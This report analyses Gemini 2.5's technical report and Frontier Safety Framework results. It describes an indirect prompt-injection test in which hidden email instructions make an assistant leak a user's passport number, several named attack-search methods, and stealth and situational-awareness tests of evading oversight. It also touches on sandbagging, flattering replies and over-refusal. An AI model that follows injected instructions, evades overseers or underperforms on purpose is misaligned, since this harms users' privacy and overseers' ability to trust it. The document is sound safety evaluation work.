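# Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 technical report (2025) and its Frontier Safety Framework results

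## What the report is and what it claims Gemini 2.5 can do

Gemini 2.5 is a family of AI models that Google released in 2025. The models accept text, images, audio and video, and answer mostly in text. *Gemini 2.5* (Gemini Team, 2025), the technical report, describes how Google built the models, how they scored on tests of knowledge, mathematics and programming, and what happened when testers tried to make them misbehave. The report is about 70 pages long and dated June 17, 2025. The Gemini Team has more than 3,000 members. Google posted the report on the preprint server arXiv in July and kept revising it until December.

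The revised *Gemini 2.5* (2025) differs in places from the June version. It raises Gemini 2.5 Pro's score on LiveCodeBench, a test of writing Python programs, from 69.0% to 74.2%. Its introduction also adds the finding that 2.5 Pro had reached none of the capability levels that Google's safety policy treats as dangerous. The scores below come from the revision.

The Gemini 2.5 technical report covers four models in detail. Gemini 2.5 Pro is the strongest, and 2.5 Flash is a faster, cheaper version. The other two, 2.0 Flash and 2.0 Flash-Lite, are from the previous generation. The report also briefly describes experimental offshoots such as Deep Think, which runs several lines of reasoning in parallel before answering.

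By the time the report appeared, people outside Google had been using 2.5 Pro for nearly three months. Google opened an experimental version to the public on March 25, announcing it in a launch post also titled *Gemini 2.5* (Kavukcuoglu, 2025). It replaced that version with previews in May and June, then with a generally available release on June 17. The versions are usually identified by date, as 03-25, 05-06, 06-05 and 06-17. Google and its outside testers did not run every test on the same version, so a result for one is only indirect evidence about the next.

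### Terms the rest depends on

Google's technical reports are long papers that cover a whole family of models, while its model cards are much shorter and cover one model or a few closely related models. Google DeepMind's index page, *Model cards*, describes the cards as simple, structured overviews of a model's design and evaluation. Google published a card for 2.5 Pro in April 2025, which critics said had too little detail, and a fuller technical report followed.

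Red teaming means attacking a model to find out what makes it misbehave. People can do this by hand, typing requests that a malicious user might try, or they can have other AI models do it. Google relied heavily on the automated method.

The Frontier Safety Framework (FSF) is Google DeepMind's policy for testing its strongest models for capabilities that could cause severe harm. Google DeepMind released it in May 2024 and updated it in February 2025. It covers four areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; the automation of AI research; and deceptive alignment, meaning a model that covertly works against the people overseeing it. In each area, the framework defines one or more critical capability levels (CCLs), at which a model may pose a significant risk of severe harm unless Google adds protections. Testers compare a model's results with an alert threshold,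 an internal score set well below the CCL, and reaching that threshold triggers a response plan. If a model stays under the threshold, Google infers that no model is likely to reach the CCL before the next regular round of tests. This inference assumes that capabilities grow fairly smoothly, because a sudden jump between rounds could take a model past both the threshold and the CCL.

### How the models work

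Gemini 2.5 models are sparse mixture-of-experts transformers. The transformer is the standard design for large language models, which read and write text as tokens (words or pieces of words). An ordinary transformer processes every token with all of its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. In a sparse mixture of experts, the parameters form separate groups, called experts, and the network learns to send each token through only some of them. This lets Google make the model larger without a matching rise in the cost of running it.

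The bigger change from earlier Gemini models is what Google calls thinking. Earlier models began answering immediately, but Google trained the 2.5 models to work through a problem first. It used reinforcement learning, a method in which a model makes many attempts and training strengthens whatever earned a high reward. Some rewards came from answers that could be verified, others from the judgment of another model. A 2.5 model may run tens of thousands of computing steps before replying. The model controls how long it thinks, but a user can save money or time by setting a thinking budget, a limit in tokens. When the Gemini Team varied the budget on three benchmarks in mathematics, science and programming, accuracy rose with the budget, so a score for 2.5 Pro depends partly on how much computing the tester allowed.

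Gemini 2.5 Pro has a context of up to a million tokens, meaning it can process that much material at once. This is enough for the whole of *Moby Dick* or about three hours of video at low resolution. Google trained the smaller 2.5 models partly by distillation, in which a small model is trained to reproduce the probabilities that a larger one assigns to each possible next token. Storing those probabilities for the entire vocabulary would have taken too much storage, so Google approximated them by keeping only a limited number for each position.

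Google does not disclose Gemini 2.5's parameter count or number of experts. It says it trained the models on its own TPUv5p chips in pods of 8,960, but not how many pods it used or for how long. It gives the kinds of training data (web documents, code, images, audio and video) and the cutoff date of January 2025, but not the quantities. Outsiders therefore cannot work out how much computing the training took, or how much of the improvement over Gemini 1.5 came from scale and how much from better methods.

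### The scores

The Gemini Team mainly compares Gemini 2.5 with Gemini 1.5 Pro, the team's flagship a year earlier. The table also includes two of the rival models the team chose, OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus.

| Test | Task | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Gemini 2.5 Pro | o3 | Claude 4 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | Competition mathematics | 17.5% | 88.0% | 88.9% | 75.5% |
| GPQA diamond | Expert-written science questions | 58.1% | 86.4% | 83.3% | 79.6% |
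| Humanity's Last Exam | Very hard questions from many fields | 4.6% | 21.6% | 20.3% | 10.7% |
| SimpleQA | Factual recall without web search | 24.9% | 54.0% | 48.6% | – |
| Aider Polyglot | Editing code in six languages | 16.9% | 82.2% | 79.6% | 72.0% |
| SWE-bench Verified, single attempt | Real programming tasks from GitHub | 22.3% | 59.6% | 69.1% | 72.5% |

The gains over 1.5 Pro are too large to be noise. Leaked answers are a more serious worry, since public test questions are on the web and can end up in training data. The Gemini Team filtered its data for near-copies of test questions, matching both wording and meaning, but calls such leakage a persistent challenge. It also reports that the score on HiddenMath-Hard, a test it kept off the web, rose from 44.3% to 80.5%. Only Google can run that test, but the rise is some evidence that the mathematical improvement is real.

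Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest among the models compared on GPQA, Humanity's Last Exam, SimpleQA and Aider Polyglot, though it led o3 by only 1.3 points on Humanity's Last Exam. On AIME, it scored slightly below o3 and 4.7 points below OpenAI's smaller o4-mini. AIME has thirty questions worth 3.3 points each, so the gap to o3 is equivalent to less than a third of a question.

The reliability of these rankings depends on where the rivals' numbers came from. The team usually took them from the companies that make the models, with several exceptions. For Aider Polyglot and Humanity's Last Exam it used public leaderboards, so Gemini's lead on those two benchmarks is better supported than its lead on GPQA.

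SWE-bench Verified scores are the hardest to compare because each company built its own scaffold, the program a model needs to open files, edit them and run code during the test. The Gemini Team says the results "aren't directly comparable". Scaffolding probably does not explain all of Gemini's deficit, though, because Google had every reason to fit its scaffold to its own model and still finished almost 13 points behind Claude 4 Opus. When both companies sampled several attempts and selected among them, Gemini's score rose to 67.2% and Claude's to 79.4%, a gap of about 12 points. The team quotes the 67.2% in its text, and a reader who compares that figure with a rival's single-attempt score will think Gemini did better than it did.

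### A million tokens, and a very long game

Google emphasized the million-token context, which was longer than any other model in its main comparison could accept. But a model can accept a long text without using it well, as MRCR-V2 shows. In this test, a long input contains many similar requests and replies, and the model must find the right one among eight close matches. On inputs of up to 128,000 tokens, 2.5 Pro averaged 58.0%, just ahead of o3. At one million tokens, it scored 16.4%, below the smaller 2.5 Flash (21.0%) and not far above the old 1.5 Pro (12.1%). Its score fell less on LOFT, a simpler retrieval test, from 87.0% to 69.8%.

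The other evidence about long tasks comes from a video game. On March 28, 2025, Joel Zhang, a developer unaffiliated with Google, began streaming 2.5 Pro playing *Pokémon Blue*, a Game Boy game in which the player trains creatures, navigates mazes and defeats a series of opponents. The model finished on May 2, after 813 hours. During that run, Zhang kept changing the harness, the program that passes the state of the game to the model and turns its replies into button presses. A second run, which began on May 22 and used the same harness throughout, took 406.5 hours.

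The halved time is not a reliable measure of the model's progress, because the harness and instructions also changed. The first run used version 03-25 and the second used 05-06. By the second run, Zhang had changed the harness to help where the model got stuck. He had also told the model to play as a complete newcomer, because half-remembered facts were misleading it. In earlier play, it had spent many hours looking for a cup of tea that exists only in a remake of the game. A cleaner comparison used the same harness for 2.5 Pro and 2.5 Flash, and the choice of model made a large difference.

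The harness did a great deal of the work. The model read the screen poorly, so Zhang supplied the necessary information as text taken from the game's memory. When he removed the images altogether for a stretch, it played about as well as before. The harness also:

- drew a map of every square the player had explored;
- condensed the history into a summary every 100 turns;
- had a second copy of Gemini criticize the first every 25 turns;
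- offered two helper tools, also copies of Gemini with special instructions, for finding routes and solving boulder puzzles.

Zhang added the boulder tool after the model had solved two of the four puzzles in one cave unaided and then slowed down.

Although it had all this help, 2.5 Pro pursued goals over hundreds of hours and carried out multi-step chains of errands, which short benchmarks do not test. Once it landed on a square that it could not walk out of because the harness pressed buttons too slowly. After four hours of failed attempts, it escaped by flying to another town. That trap cannot occur in the ordinary game, so the solution was not in the model's training data.

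As the context grew well past 100,000 tokens, 2.5 Pro tended to repeat actions from its own history instead of making new plans. The Gemini Team calls this observation anecdotal, since it comes from one game and one harness, but it is consistent with the MRCR-V2 scores. The model could apparently reason reliably only over a context much shorter than the window Google advertised.

### Did Google tune for the tests?

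Zvi Mowshowitz, a commentator who reviewed the June models, raised a different doubt about the scores. He did not accuse Google of cheating. His charge was that it had optimized for benchmarks, and for things that resemble benchmarks, in the later stages of training, and that the models were less pleasant and less useful as a result. What bothered him most was LMArena, a site where people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the one they prefer. The Gemini Team displays its LMArena ratings prominently, and 2.5 Pro stood 122 points above 1.5 Pro. On the usual formula for such ratings,

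expected share of votes = 1 / (1 + 10^(−122/400)) ≈ 0.67,

so 2.5 Pro would win about two votes in three against its predecessor. But voters may like flattery, and Mowshowitz and a number of other users complained that the June preview heaped praise on whoever was typing. He pointed out too that this version had gained on LMArena while slipping on LiveBench, a set of tests that does not depend on votes.

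Complaints from heavy users are weak evidence about how a company trained its model, but Google's own account gives the charge some support. The Gemini Team writes that it aimed at particular tests when improving long-context performance, among them LOFT and MRCR-V2, and it reports results on the same tests. This isn't dishonest, since developers need something to guide their work. But because those scores were partly targets, they are a poor guide to how the model will do on work that nobody scored. The 16.4% score at a million tokens also shows that aiming at a test can sometimes achieve little.

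These numbers are now out of date. Google's most capable model is Gemini 4 Carbon, which became generally available on November 10, 2026 (Franzen, 2026, *Google Gemini 4 Carbon is now publicly available*). Google DeepMind compares it with rivals on newer tests, none of them in the table above, and reports a score of 96.2% on a long-context test that runs from 256,000 to a million tokens. The argument over tuning has continued. *Google stands by Gemini 4 performance as some claim it 'struggles'* (Schoon, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that Google employees found Gemini 4's real-world performance did not always match its benchmark scores.

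## Automated red teaming: harmful answers and hijacked email

In automated red teaming (ART), attacking models search for successful attacks by adjusting their requests to what has worked so far, whereas a benchmark puts the same questions to every model. Google used ART on Gemini 2.5 to find requests that draw harmful or unhelpful answers, and to find hidden instructions that make an email assistant act against its user.

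### The search for harmful answers

*Gemini 2.5* describes a method in which Gemini models play every part. Some are attackers, instructed to cause a particular failure, such as an answer that breaks a safety policy. An attacker sends the target model a request in ordinary language. Like a member of the public, it sees only the reply, not the target's parameters. Other Gemini models score the reply against the policy, and the attacker receives the score as a reward that guides its next attempts.

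Google gives the attackers and judges starting material such as policy guidelines, topics in the news and past incidents. Policy experts contribute some of the guidelines, and Gemini drafts others for people to review. The search finds thousands of useful examples an hour, and Google uses the failures to build new tests and training data. A falling failure rate may therefore partly reflect training on the kinds of failure this method finds, and tests with a different attacker might show less improvement.

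The Gemini Team publishes two failure rates from ART, one for dangerous content and one for helpfulness violations. Dangerous content includes promoting suicide or giving instructions for activities that could cause real-world harm. A helpfulness violation is an answer that fails the user, for example by refusing a harmless request.

| Model | Helpfulness violations | Dangerous-content violations |
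|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 8.9% | 43.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6.1% | 24.3% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 9.5% | 38.3% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 8.1% | 25.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.6% | 26.9% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro did far better than 1.5 Pro on both measures. But on dangerous content, the Flash models' big improvement came with the 2.0 generation, and 2.5 Flash did 1.7 points worse than 2.0 Flash. The report does not give the number of attacks, so nobody outside Google can tell whether that small difference is more than chance.

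The 24.3% figure comes from attackers that searched for failures and learned from each score. Most people never ask for anything dangerous, so it does not mean that a quarter of Gemini's answers are dangerous. The figure is useful for comparing models tested with the same search, but much less useful for estimating harm, partly because the team does not explain what counts as one attempt.

Using Gemini models for every role could also make the target look safer than it is. If the models share a blind spot, the attackers may never try the request that would expose it, and the judges may pass a harmful answer. Google reduces this risk by having people write policies and attack the models by hand, but it publishes no failure rates from the human attacks. It also gives an ART rate for only one of the six kinds of harmful content that its policies forbid.

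### Fixed prompts, and a gain that shrank

Google also tracks safety with automated tests that do not adapt to the model's answers. It publishes these results only as changes from Gemini 1.5. 2.5 Pro has three sets of results because the May update of Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) covered two earlier versions of the model. In the first three rows below, a minus sign means fewer violations than 1.5 Pro, and in the last two, a plus sign means improvement.

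| Test | Card, 03-25 | Card, 05-06 | Technical report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations, text | −7.0% | −8.6% | −0.9% |
| Violations, multilingual text | −2.1% | −1.9% | −3.5% |
| Violations, image input | −0.8% | −2.8% | +1.8% |
| Tone | +5.7% | +7.9% | +18.4% |
| Helpfulness and instruction following | +4.3% | +10.9% | +14.8% |

Between May and June, most of the reported gain on English text disappeared, and a small gain on images became a small loss. The Gemini Team warns that it had recently updated the text tests to cover more risks, so those results are not comparable with those in earlier cards. The update may explain the change in the text figures, but the warning applies only to the two text rows. The image result may have changed because the later model was worse, because Google altered that test too, or by chance, and the published figures are not enough to tell which.

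Google says the safety scores were weak because it trained the 2.5 models to refuse less, after the 2.0 models refused too many harmless requests. A model that answers more borderline requests produces more answers that an automated judge might flag. Staff who read the flagged answers found that nearly all were false positives or "not egregious". The real violations were mostly sexually suggestive or hateful passages that users had explicitly asked for, often in creative work such as historical fiction.

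The Flash models provide some support for this, because Google measured both 2.0 Flash and 2.5 Flash against 1.5 Flash. Helpfulness fell 13.2% for 2.0 Flash and rose 13.6% for 2.5 Flash. Violations on English text fell 12.7% for 2.0 Flash but only 8.2% for 2.5 Flash, while violations on multilingual text fell 7.8% for 2.0 Flash and rose 1.1% for 2.5 Flash. Google seems to have given up some of the earlier safety gain to get a more helpful model. The fixed prompts found 2.0 Flash less helpful than 1.5 Flash, but ART recorded fewer helpfulness violations for it, so the two methods probably measure different things as "helpfulness".

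Readers cannot judge how much these changes matter without knowing the absolute violation rates. Google describes the changes in its card as absolute, which suggests percentage points. A fall of 0.9 points would remove almost half of all violations if the starting rate were 2%, but only about 2% of them if it were 40%. The Gemini Team also does not give the number of flagged answers, the share that were false positives, or a definition of "egregious". If the judge often flags harmless answers, the improvements it recorded are also in doubt.

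A group outside the development team ran further tests with prompts it kept from the developers. The group found that Gemini 2.5 had lower violation rates than the 1.5 and 2.0 models for most kinds of input. Images drew more violations than other inputs, which fits the weak image score above, and rates were slightly higher when the model's thinking was visible. Google gives no figures for these findings. It says strict comparison between generations is difficult because it keeps changing the prompts to reflect new risks.

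### The hijacked email assistant

Google also used ART to test indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads for a user. The test used a simulated assistant that could summarize a user's recent email and send messages. In the test, the user mentions private information, in this case an invented passport number, and later asks for a summary of recent email, which includes a message from the attacker containing a hidden instruction. The attack succeeds if Gemini sends the private information to the attacker instead of just summarizing the email.

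Google built the hidden instructions with three automated attacks, which differ in what the attacker can observe. The target model gives Actor Critic and Beam Search the probability that the current attempt will succeed. Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP) receives only the text of the model's replies. Google's *How we estimate the risk from prompt injection attacks on AI systems* says that weak attacks reveal little about how vulnerable a system is, so Google made its attacks as strong as it could.

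The Gemini Team then tested the resulting instructions on 500 conversations that the attacks had not used. The instructions could not be tailored to what the user had said. The attack success rate is the share of these 500 conversations in which the best instruction caused the model to leak the information.

| Attack | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
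| Actor Critic | 98.2% | 61.4% | 68.0% | 40.8% |
| Beam Search | 99.4% | 63.8% | 67.2% | 4.2% |
| TAP | 87.8% | 30.8% | 98.4% | 53.6% |

The team does not give the 1.5 Pro figures, but they can be calculated from the drops it reports. For example, Actor Critic's rate fell by 36.8 points to 61.4%, so it was 98.2% against 1.5 Pro. In the 500 conversations, leaks fell from 491 to 307.

The team credits the improvement to adversarial training, in which the model is trained on attacks so that it learns to resist them. Google added this training for prompt injection in the 2.5 generation. Comparing with 1.5 Pro overstates its effect, however, because some of the resistance was already present in 2.0. Under Beam Search, 2.5 Pro was only 3.4 points better than 2.0 Flash, a gap that could easily be due to chance with 500 conversations. The largest gains over 2.0 Flash were those against TAP and 2.5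 Flash's gain under Beam Search.

The Gemini Team also states that 2.5 Pro is less resilient than 2.5 Flash. This is true for Actor Critic and Beam Search, but TAP succeeded much less often against Pro. Which model is safer depends on what the attacker can see. An attacker who sees probabilities as well as replies can use all three methods, and the best method against each model succeeds 63.8% of the time for Pro and 53.6% for Flash. An attacker who sees only text is limited to TAP, which succeeds 30.8% of the time against Pro and 53.6% against Flash, so Pro is safer in that case. Most outsiders are probably closer to having text-only access.

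The team explains Pro's weakness by arguing that a more capable model is harder to protect. It similarly argues that 2.0 Flash did worse than 1.5 Flash against TAP because a model that is better at following elaborate natural-language scenarios is also easier to mislead with them. This is plausible, but Pro's better result against TAP counts against it, and the team ran no experiment to separate capability from other differences between the models.

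### Is 4.2% low enough?

Mowshowitz thought the results were bad news for anyone planning to let a model read their inbox. He argued that even a small failure rate is a serious problem in security, and he would not accept the 4.2% in the table, let alone 30% or 60%. Sending one message to 10,000 people costs almost nothing, and if the test conditions held for all of them, a 4.2% success rate would produce 420 leaks. The 4.2% is also the most favorable figure for Flash, and an attacker who failed with Beam Search, the method behind it, could switch to TAP.

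Google DeepMind's *Advancing Gemini's security safeguards* (2025), published a month before the technical report, called Gemini 2.5 the company's most secure model family yet but acknowledged that no model is completely immune. SecurityWeek, covering the white paper behind that announcement, described the realistic aim as making attacks harder and more expensive. It cited a fall in the TAP attack's success rate from 99.8% for Gemini 2.0 to 53.6% for Gemini 2.5. By that standard the training worked, though an attack that succeeds about half the time is still cheap to carry out.

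The table also covers only the model itself, without the defenses Google builds around it in its products. Google's *Mitigating prompt injection attacks* describes some of these defenses, including classifiers that look for malicious content and a step that asks the user to confirm risky actions. They may partly explain why such attacks were not more common, a question Mowshowitz raised. The technical report gives no attack success rate for the protected product, so it doesn't show how much the defenses help. Google has since described a continuing program in which human teams and automated tools look for new attacks on Gemini in Google's office software.

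### Later results

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports a public competition in which Gemini 2.5 Pro was the most vulnerable model. Of about 19,600 attempts against it, 8.5% succeeded, compared with 0.5% of about 12,000 against Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant model. Attacks on Gemini succeeded most often when it was operating a computer, at 16.2%. These rates are lower than those in Google's own tests partly because the competition counted every failed attempt, while Google counted only the best instruction its search had found.

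The Gemini 3 models showed no clear improvement. In *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark of attacks against AI agents, attacks succeeded 23.2% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Flash and 20.2% against Gemini 3 Flash Preview, though the newer model had only 94 trials. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite Preview had the highest rate of any model tested, 41.9%. In *LivePI* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest rate of the five models, 29.6%. Email attacks in that study were less effective than most others, succeeding between 2% and 20% of the time depending on the model.

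Gemini 4 looks much stronger. In PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach*, which tests agents on long office tasks, attacks on Gemini 4 Carbon succeeded 2.4% of the time, give or take 2.2 points. This was the lowest rate among 22 models, ahead of GPT-6 Astra at 7.6% and Claude Fable 5.2 at 10.0%. PromptArmor sells AI security, so it has a commercial interest in showing that attacks work, which makes its low figure fairly credible. The 2.4% cannot be compared directly with the 61.4% from 2025 because the tasks and attacks were different. In the same test, attacks on Gemini 3.6 Flash succeeded 22.4% of the time, so the protection of Google's users still depends heavily on which Gemini model processes their email.

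## The Frontier Safety Framework tests: CBRN, cyberattack, AI research and deception

Under its Frontier Safety Framework (FSF), Google DeepMind tests a model for skills that a serious attacker would need, then uses the scores to argue what people could do with the model. The tests are indirect because Google can't run an attack with a weapon of mass destruction the way it can run one on an email assistant to measure how easily it is hijacked. *Gemini 2.5* covers four areas and concludes that 2.5 Pro, in versions up to 06-17, reached no critical capability level (CCL) in any of them.

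When a model scores below the alert threshold, Google infers that no model will soon reach the CCL. This inference depends on capabilities growing smoothly and on the tests resembling the real danger closely enough for a model's failure to be reassuring. The testers must also get the model's best work out of it, because an attacker with better tools might succeed where they failed. And the gap between the threshold and the CCL must be wider than the progress models make between rounds of testing.

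Outsiders cannot check that gap because Google keeps most of the thresholds private and does not say how far apart the rounds are. Readers learn that 2.5 Pro was below a threshold, but not by how much. In cybersecurity, the model exceeded the threshold, so "not reached" is based on Google's direct judgment that the model fell short of the CCL.

### Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons

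The CCL in this area, CBRN Uplift Level 1, describes a model that can "significantly assist a low-resourced actor with dual-use scientific protocols", leading to "a substantial increase in ability to cause a mass casualty event". Dual-use protocols are procedures that serve ordinary research but could also help someone make a weapon.

Google began with three external sets of multiple-choice questions: SecureBio VMQA on virology, LAB-Bench on practical biology research, and the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) on biology and chemistry. Testers shuffled the answer choices over 100 runs so that a bias toward certain answer positions would not distort the scores. Gemini 2.5 Pro beat the best earlier Gemini model on every benchmark by a statistically significant margin.

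The Gemini Team treats the knowledge in these questions as necessary but not sufficient for causing harm. Low scores would therefore have been good evidence of safety. High scores remove that evidence without showing that the model is dangerous, since someone who knows the answers may still fail in the laboratory. VMQA was an early version of the test described in *Virology Capabilities Test* (Götting et al., 2025), on which the best model tested outscored most of the expert virologists who took it. Tests of this kind could therefore do little to rule out danger.

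Google based its verdict on the model's answers to open-ended questions about biological, radiological and nuclear threats. The questions covered separate steps of a longer plan and ranged from what a layperson might ask to what only a specialist with years of experience could answer. Experts judged whether the answers were accurate, complete and usable. They found many detailed and correct, and some potentially actionable. The team concluded that the model gave "incremental uplift" over open-source search but did not consistently or completely help people through "key bottleneck stages".

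Under the bottleneck argument, an attack fails if any of its stages fails. Suppose a plan has three ordinary stages, each with a 50% chance of success, and one bottleneck with a 1% chance. The plan then works 0.125% of the time (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.01). If a model raises each ordinary stage to 90% but does not change the bottleneck, the plan works 0.73% of the time. The attacker would still almost certainly fail, which supports the team's conclusion. But the chance of success would have grown nearly sixfold, and one could reasonably call that a substantial increase in ability. Google does not specify whether it means a relative or an absolute increase.

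The team also points out that Gemini 2.0 would already provide much of the same material, but this is weak reassurance. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025), published six weeks after the technical report, defines the baseline for the same CCL in a footnote as using no generative AI. Against that baseline, help that Gemini 2.0 already gave also counts toward the CCL.

The Gemini 2.5 technical report does not give the number of experts, the rubric they used or how often they disagreed. Google asked no open-ended questions about chemical weapons in its internal tests and left chemistry to outside testers. It also did not run a trial comparing people who had the model's help with people who did not, which is the most direct way to measure uplift.

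Panoplia Laboratories later ran such a trial, in which novices were randomly assigned to do laboratory work with the help of language models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, or with the internet alone. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) mentions preliminary results, and *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) appears to report the same trial in full. In that paper, the models' help made no significant difference to whether the 153 novices completed a core set of tasks.

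This trial supports the June verdict better than any evidence Google had in June, because participants had to do the physical work. But a trial of 153 people can miss a modest benefit, and the CCL concerns people with few resources, some of whom have training. Outside testers of Gemini 3 Pro later found that it could save technically trained users time, but that it helped others little and sometimes hindered them. "Not reached" is therefore fairly convincing for novices, but less so for a trained person working alone on a small budget.

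### Cyberattacks

Google defines two CCLs for cybersecurity. A model at Cyber Autonomy Level 1 could drastically reduce the cost of complete attacks on organizations with limited security, for example by automating them. A model at Cyber Uplift Level 1 could help enough with high-impact attacks to cut the cost or resources they require by a factor of ten or more.

The tests are capture-the-flag challenges, in which the model has to break into a simulated server and retrieve a hidden piece of information. Google grades them as easy (college student), medium (graduate student) or hard (experienced professional). *Gemini 2.5* gives these results for 2.5 Pro:

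| Set of challenges | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous offense suite | 74 of 76 | 11 of 13 | 1 of 13 |
| Key skills benchmark | 7 of 8 | 14 of 28 | 6 of 12 |

On the older autonomous offense suite, one success in 13 hard challenges is decent evidence against full automation. The Gemini Team acknowledges that the suite cannot rule out uplift, because a person might get help with parts of an attack that the suite doesn't cover. Google built the key skills benchmark to fill that gap. It identified four skills from real attacks: finding information about a target, writing tools, using tools and staying hidden. An outside vendor supplied 48 challenges that test these skills.

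Gemini 2.5 Pro passed the alert threshold for Cyber Uplift Level 1 because it showed what the team calls "surprisingly high aptitude" on the hard key skills challenges. The team thought a revision within the next few months might reach the critical capability level (CCL) itself. Google responded by testing more often and speeding up its work on protections.

The difficulty grades call for some caution, because how hard a task is for a person is evidently a poor guide to how hard it is for Gemini. The model solved half of the medium key skills challenges and half of the hard ones, but almost none of the hard challenges in the other suite.

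The scoring matters more. A challenge counts as solved if the model succeeds at least once, and on the key skills benchmark 2.5 Pro had 30 to 50 attempts at each challenge while the other models had 10 to 30. If a model has a chance p of succeeding on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, its chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

If each attempt has a 5% chance of success (p = 5%), a model has a 40% chance of solving the challenge within ten attempts and a 92% chance within fifty. On twelve such challenges, it would solve about 5 with ten attempts at each and about 11 with fifty. Part of the reported gain over Gemini 2.0 could therefore come from the extra attempts, but the published totals do not show how much.

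Generous counting is the right choice for ruling out a danger because an attacker can also try again, although on a real network each failure risks alerting the defenders. It also makes failures more informative, but only up to a point, since a model that fails fifty times in a row could still have a true success rate of nearly 6%.

The uplift CCL concerns how much cheaper an attack becomes for people who use the model, but the benchmark does not measure cost. In these tests the model worked alone, using a simple program that let it run commands and Python scripts, and the team does not estimate how much users would save. The team argues that the model has not reached Cyber Uplift Level 1 because it struggled with the hard challenges, which the team judges to be the most representative of real attacks.

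### AI research

A model at Machine Learning R&D Autonomy Level 1 could "fully automate the AI R&D pipeline at a competitive cost" compared with people who use AI tools. A model at Uplift Level 1 has sped up or could speed up AI progress substantially, for example to twice the 2020–2024 rate.

Google tested for autonomy with RE-Bench, a public set of seven research engineering tasks that take a skilled person several hours each. In one, the model must make a training program run faster without changing the model it produces. Google left out two tasks that need internet access, for security reasons. Each score is normalized as

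(y − y_s) / (y_r − y_s),

where y is the model's result, y_s is the result of a poor but working solution that the model starts from, and y_r is the result of a good solution by the task's human author. If the starting solution scores 20 and the author's scores 60, a model that scores 50 gets (50 − 20)/(60 − 20) = 0.75. A model that scores 70 gets 1.25, and so beats the author.

The model had 32 hours per task, split into either 43 runs of 45 minutes or 16 runs of two hours, and on most tasks only the best run counted. Across the five tasks, 2.5 Pro's best runs reached between 50% and 125% of the human reference, beating it on two tasks. One task required building a language model without basic operations such as division, which rules out the usual transformer. In one attempt, 2.5 Pro used ideas from MLP-Mixer, a less common design from the research literature.

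These are strong results for a model that Google placed below its alert threshold. Google set the threshold above human performance because it expected AI to catch up with people first on short, self-contained tasks. That is sensible, since real research involves months of context, and beating an expert at an eight-hour exercise doesn't show that a model could run a laboratory. But it also means a model can match the experts on this test without reaching the threshold. Google DeepMind later reported an average normalized score of 0.96 for Deep Think, which was still below the threshold.

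The uplift verdict is weaker, partly because Google had no dedicated test for it. In the text, the Gemini Team answers whether the model reached the CCL with "Likely no", while its summary table has a plain "CCL not reached". The team reasons that a model below the autonomy threshold probably can't speed up much of the research process either. But a coding assistant could make researchers much faster without being able to replace any of them. Comparing how quickly Google's own researchers work with and without the model would give better evidence. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) comes closer to this with a broader assessment of research at that point. It finds no significant end-to-end acceleration, but some parts of the work are becoming automated, with people still involved.

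### Deception

At Instrumental Reasoning Level 1, a model has enough stealth and situational awareness that, without further protections, Google could not rule out the model significantly undermining human control. Stealth is the ability to get around basic oversight, and situational awareness is the ability to work out how and where the model is running and use that knowledge. At Level 2, the risk remains even when people monitor the model's outputs, including its written reasoning.

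Google tested stealth and situational awareness separately. In the stealth challenges, the model had to achieve a devious objective without arousing an overseer's suspicion. In the situational awareness challenges, it had to notice facts about its own set-up and act on them. According to *Gemini 2.5*, 2.5 Pro solved 2 of 5 stealth challenges and 2 of 11 situational awareness challenges. It had 50 attempts at each challenge and never succeeded on eight of the situational awareness ones. It often failed to reason through its situation or find a credible strategy.

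Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), which compares AI companies' testing, describes Google's deception tests as highly detailed and notes that Google made them public. It also notes that the tests measure what a model can do (capability) rather than what it tends to do (propensity). This is a strength for Google's purpose, because a model's inclinations matter much less if it cannot deceive its overseers even when told to. Google DeepMind also holds that severe harm would require both basic situational awareness and stealth at the level of the best humans, so weakness in either one is reassuring.

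The argument fails if the model holds back during the test. The Gemini Team reports no check for this on 2.5 Pro, though the model's poor planning makes deliberate underperformance unlikely. By the time of Gemini 4 Argon, Google DeepMind's CBRN assessment covered whether the model knew it was being tested and whether it underperformed on purpose. Google also ran the 2025 deception tests only on version 03-25, so the verdict for 06-17 rests on the assumption that nearly three months of further work added little in this area.

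### Did a later model reach the cyber level?

The Gemini Team's forecast about cyber uplift covered "the next few months", and Google DeepMind tested two stronger models in that time. The entries for cyber and CBRN are its findings on whether the models reached the CCLs, and the rest are test scores.

| | Gemini 2.5 Pro, June 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, August 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025 |
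|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber uplift | Over alert threshold, under CCL | Over alert threshold, under CCL | Over alert threshold, under CCL |
| Hard key skills challenges | 6 of 12 | 4 of 12, after some became harder | 11 of 12 |
| CBRN uplift | Under CCL | Over alert threshold, CCL at first undecided | Under alert threshold |
| Stealth | 2 of 5 | 1 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| Situational awareness | 2 of 11 | 3 of 11 | 3 of 11 |

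By Google's account, neither model reached the cyber CCL, though Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of the test's 12 challenges. That score is not strictly comparable with the earlier 6 of 12, because Google had since made some challenges harder, while Gemini 3 Pro could search the web and was allowed up to 200 attempts at a challenge. Google DeepMind based its verdict on the model's failure to complete any of 13 new challenges that simulate attacks from start to finish.

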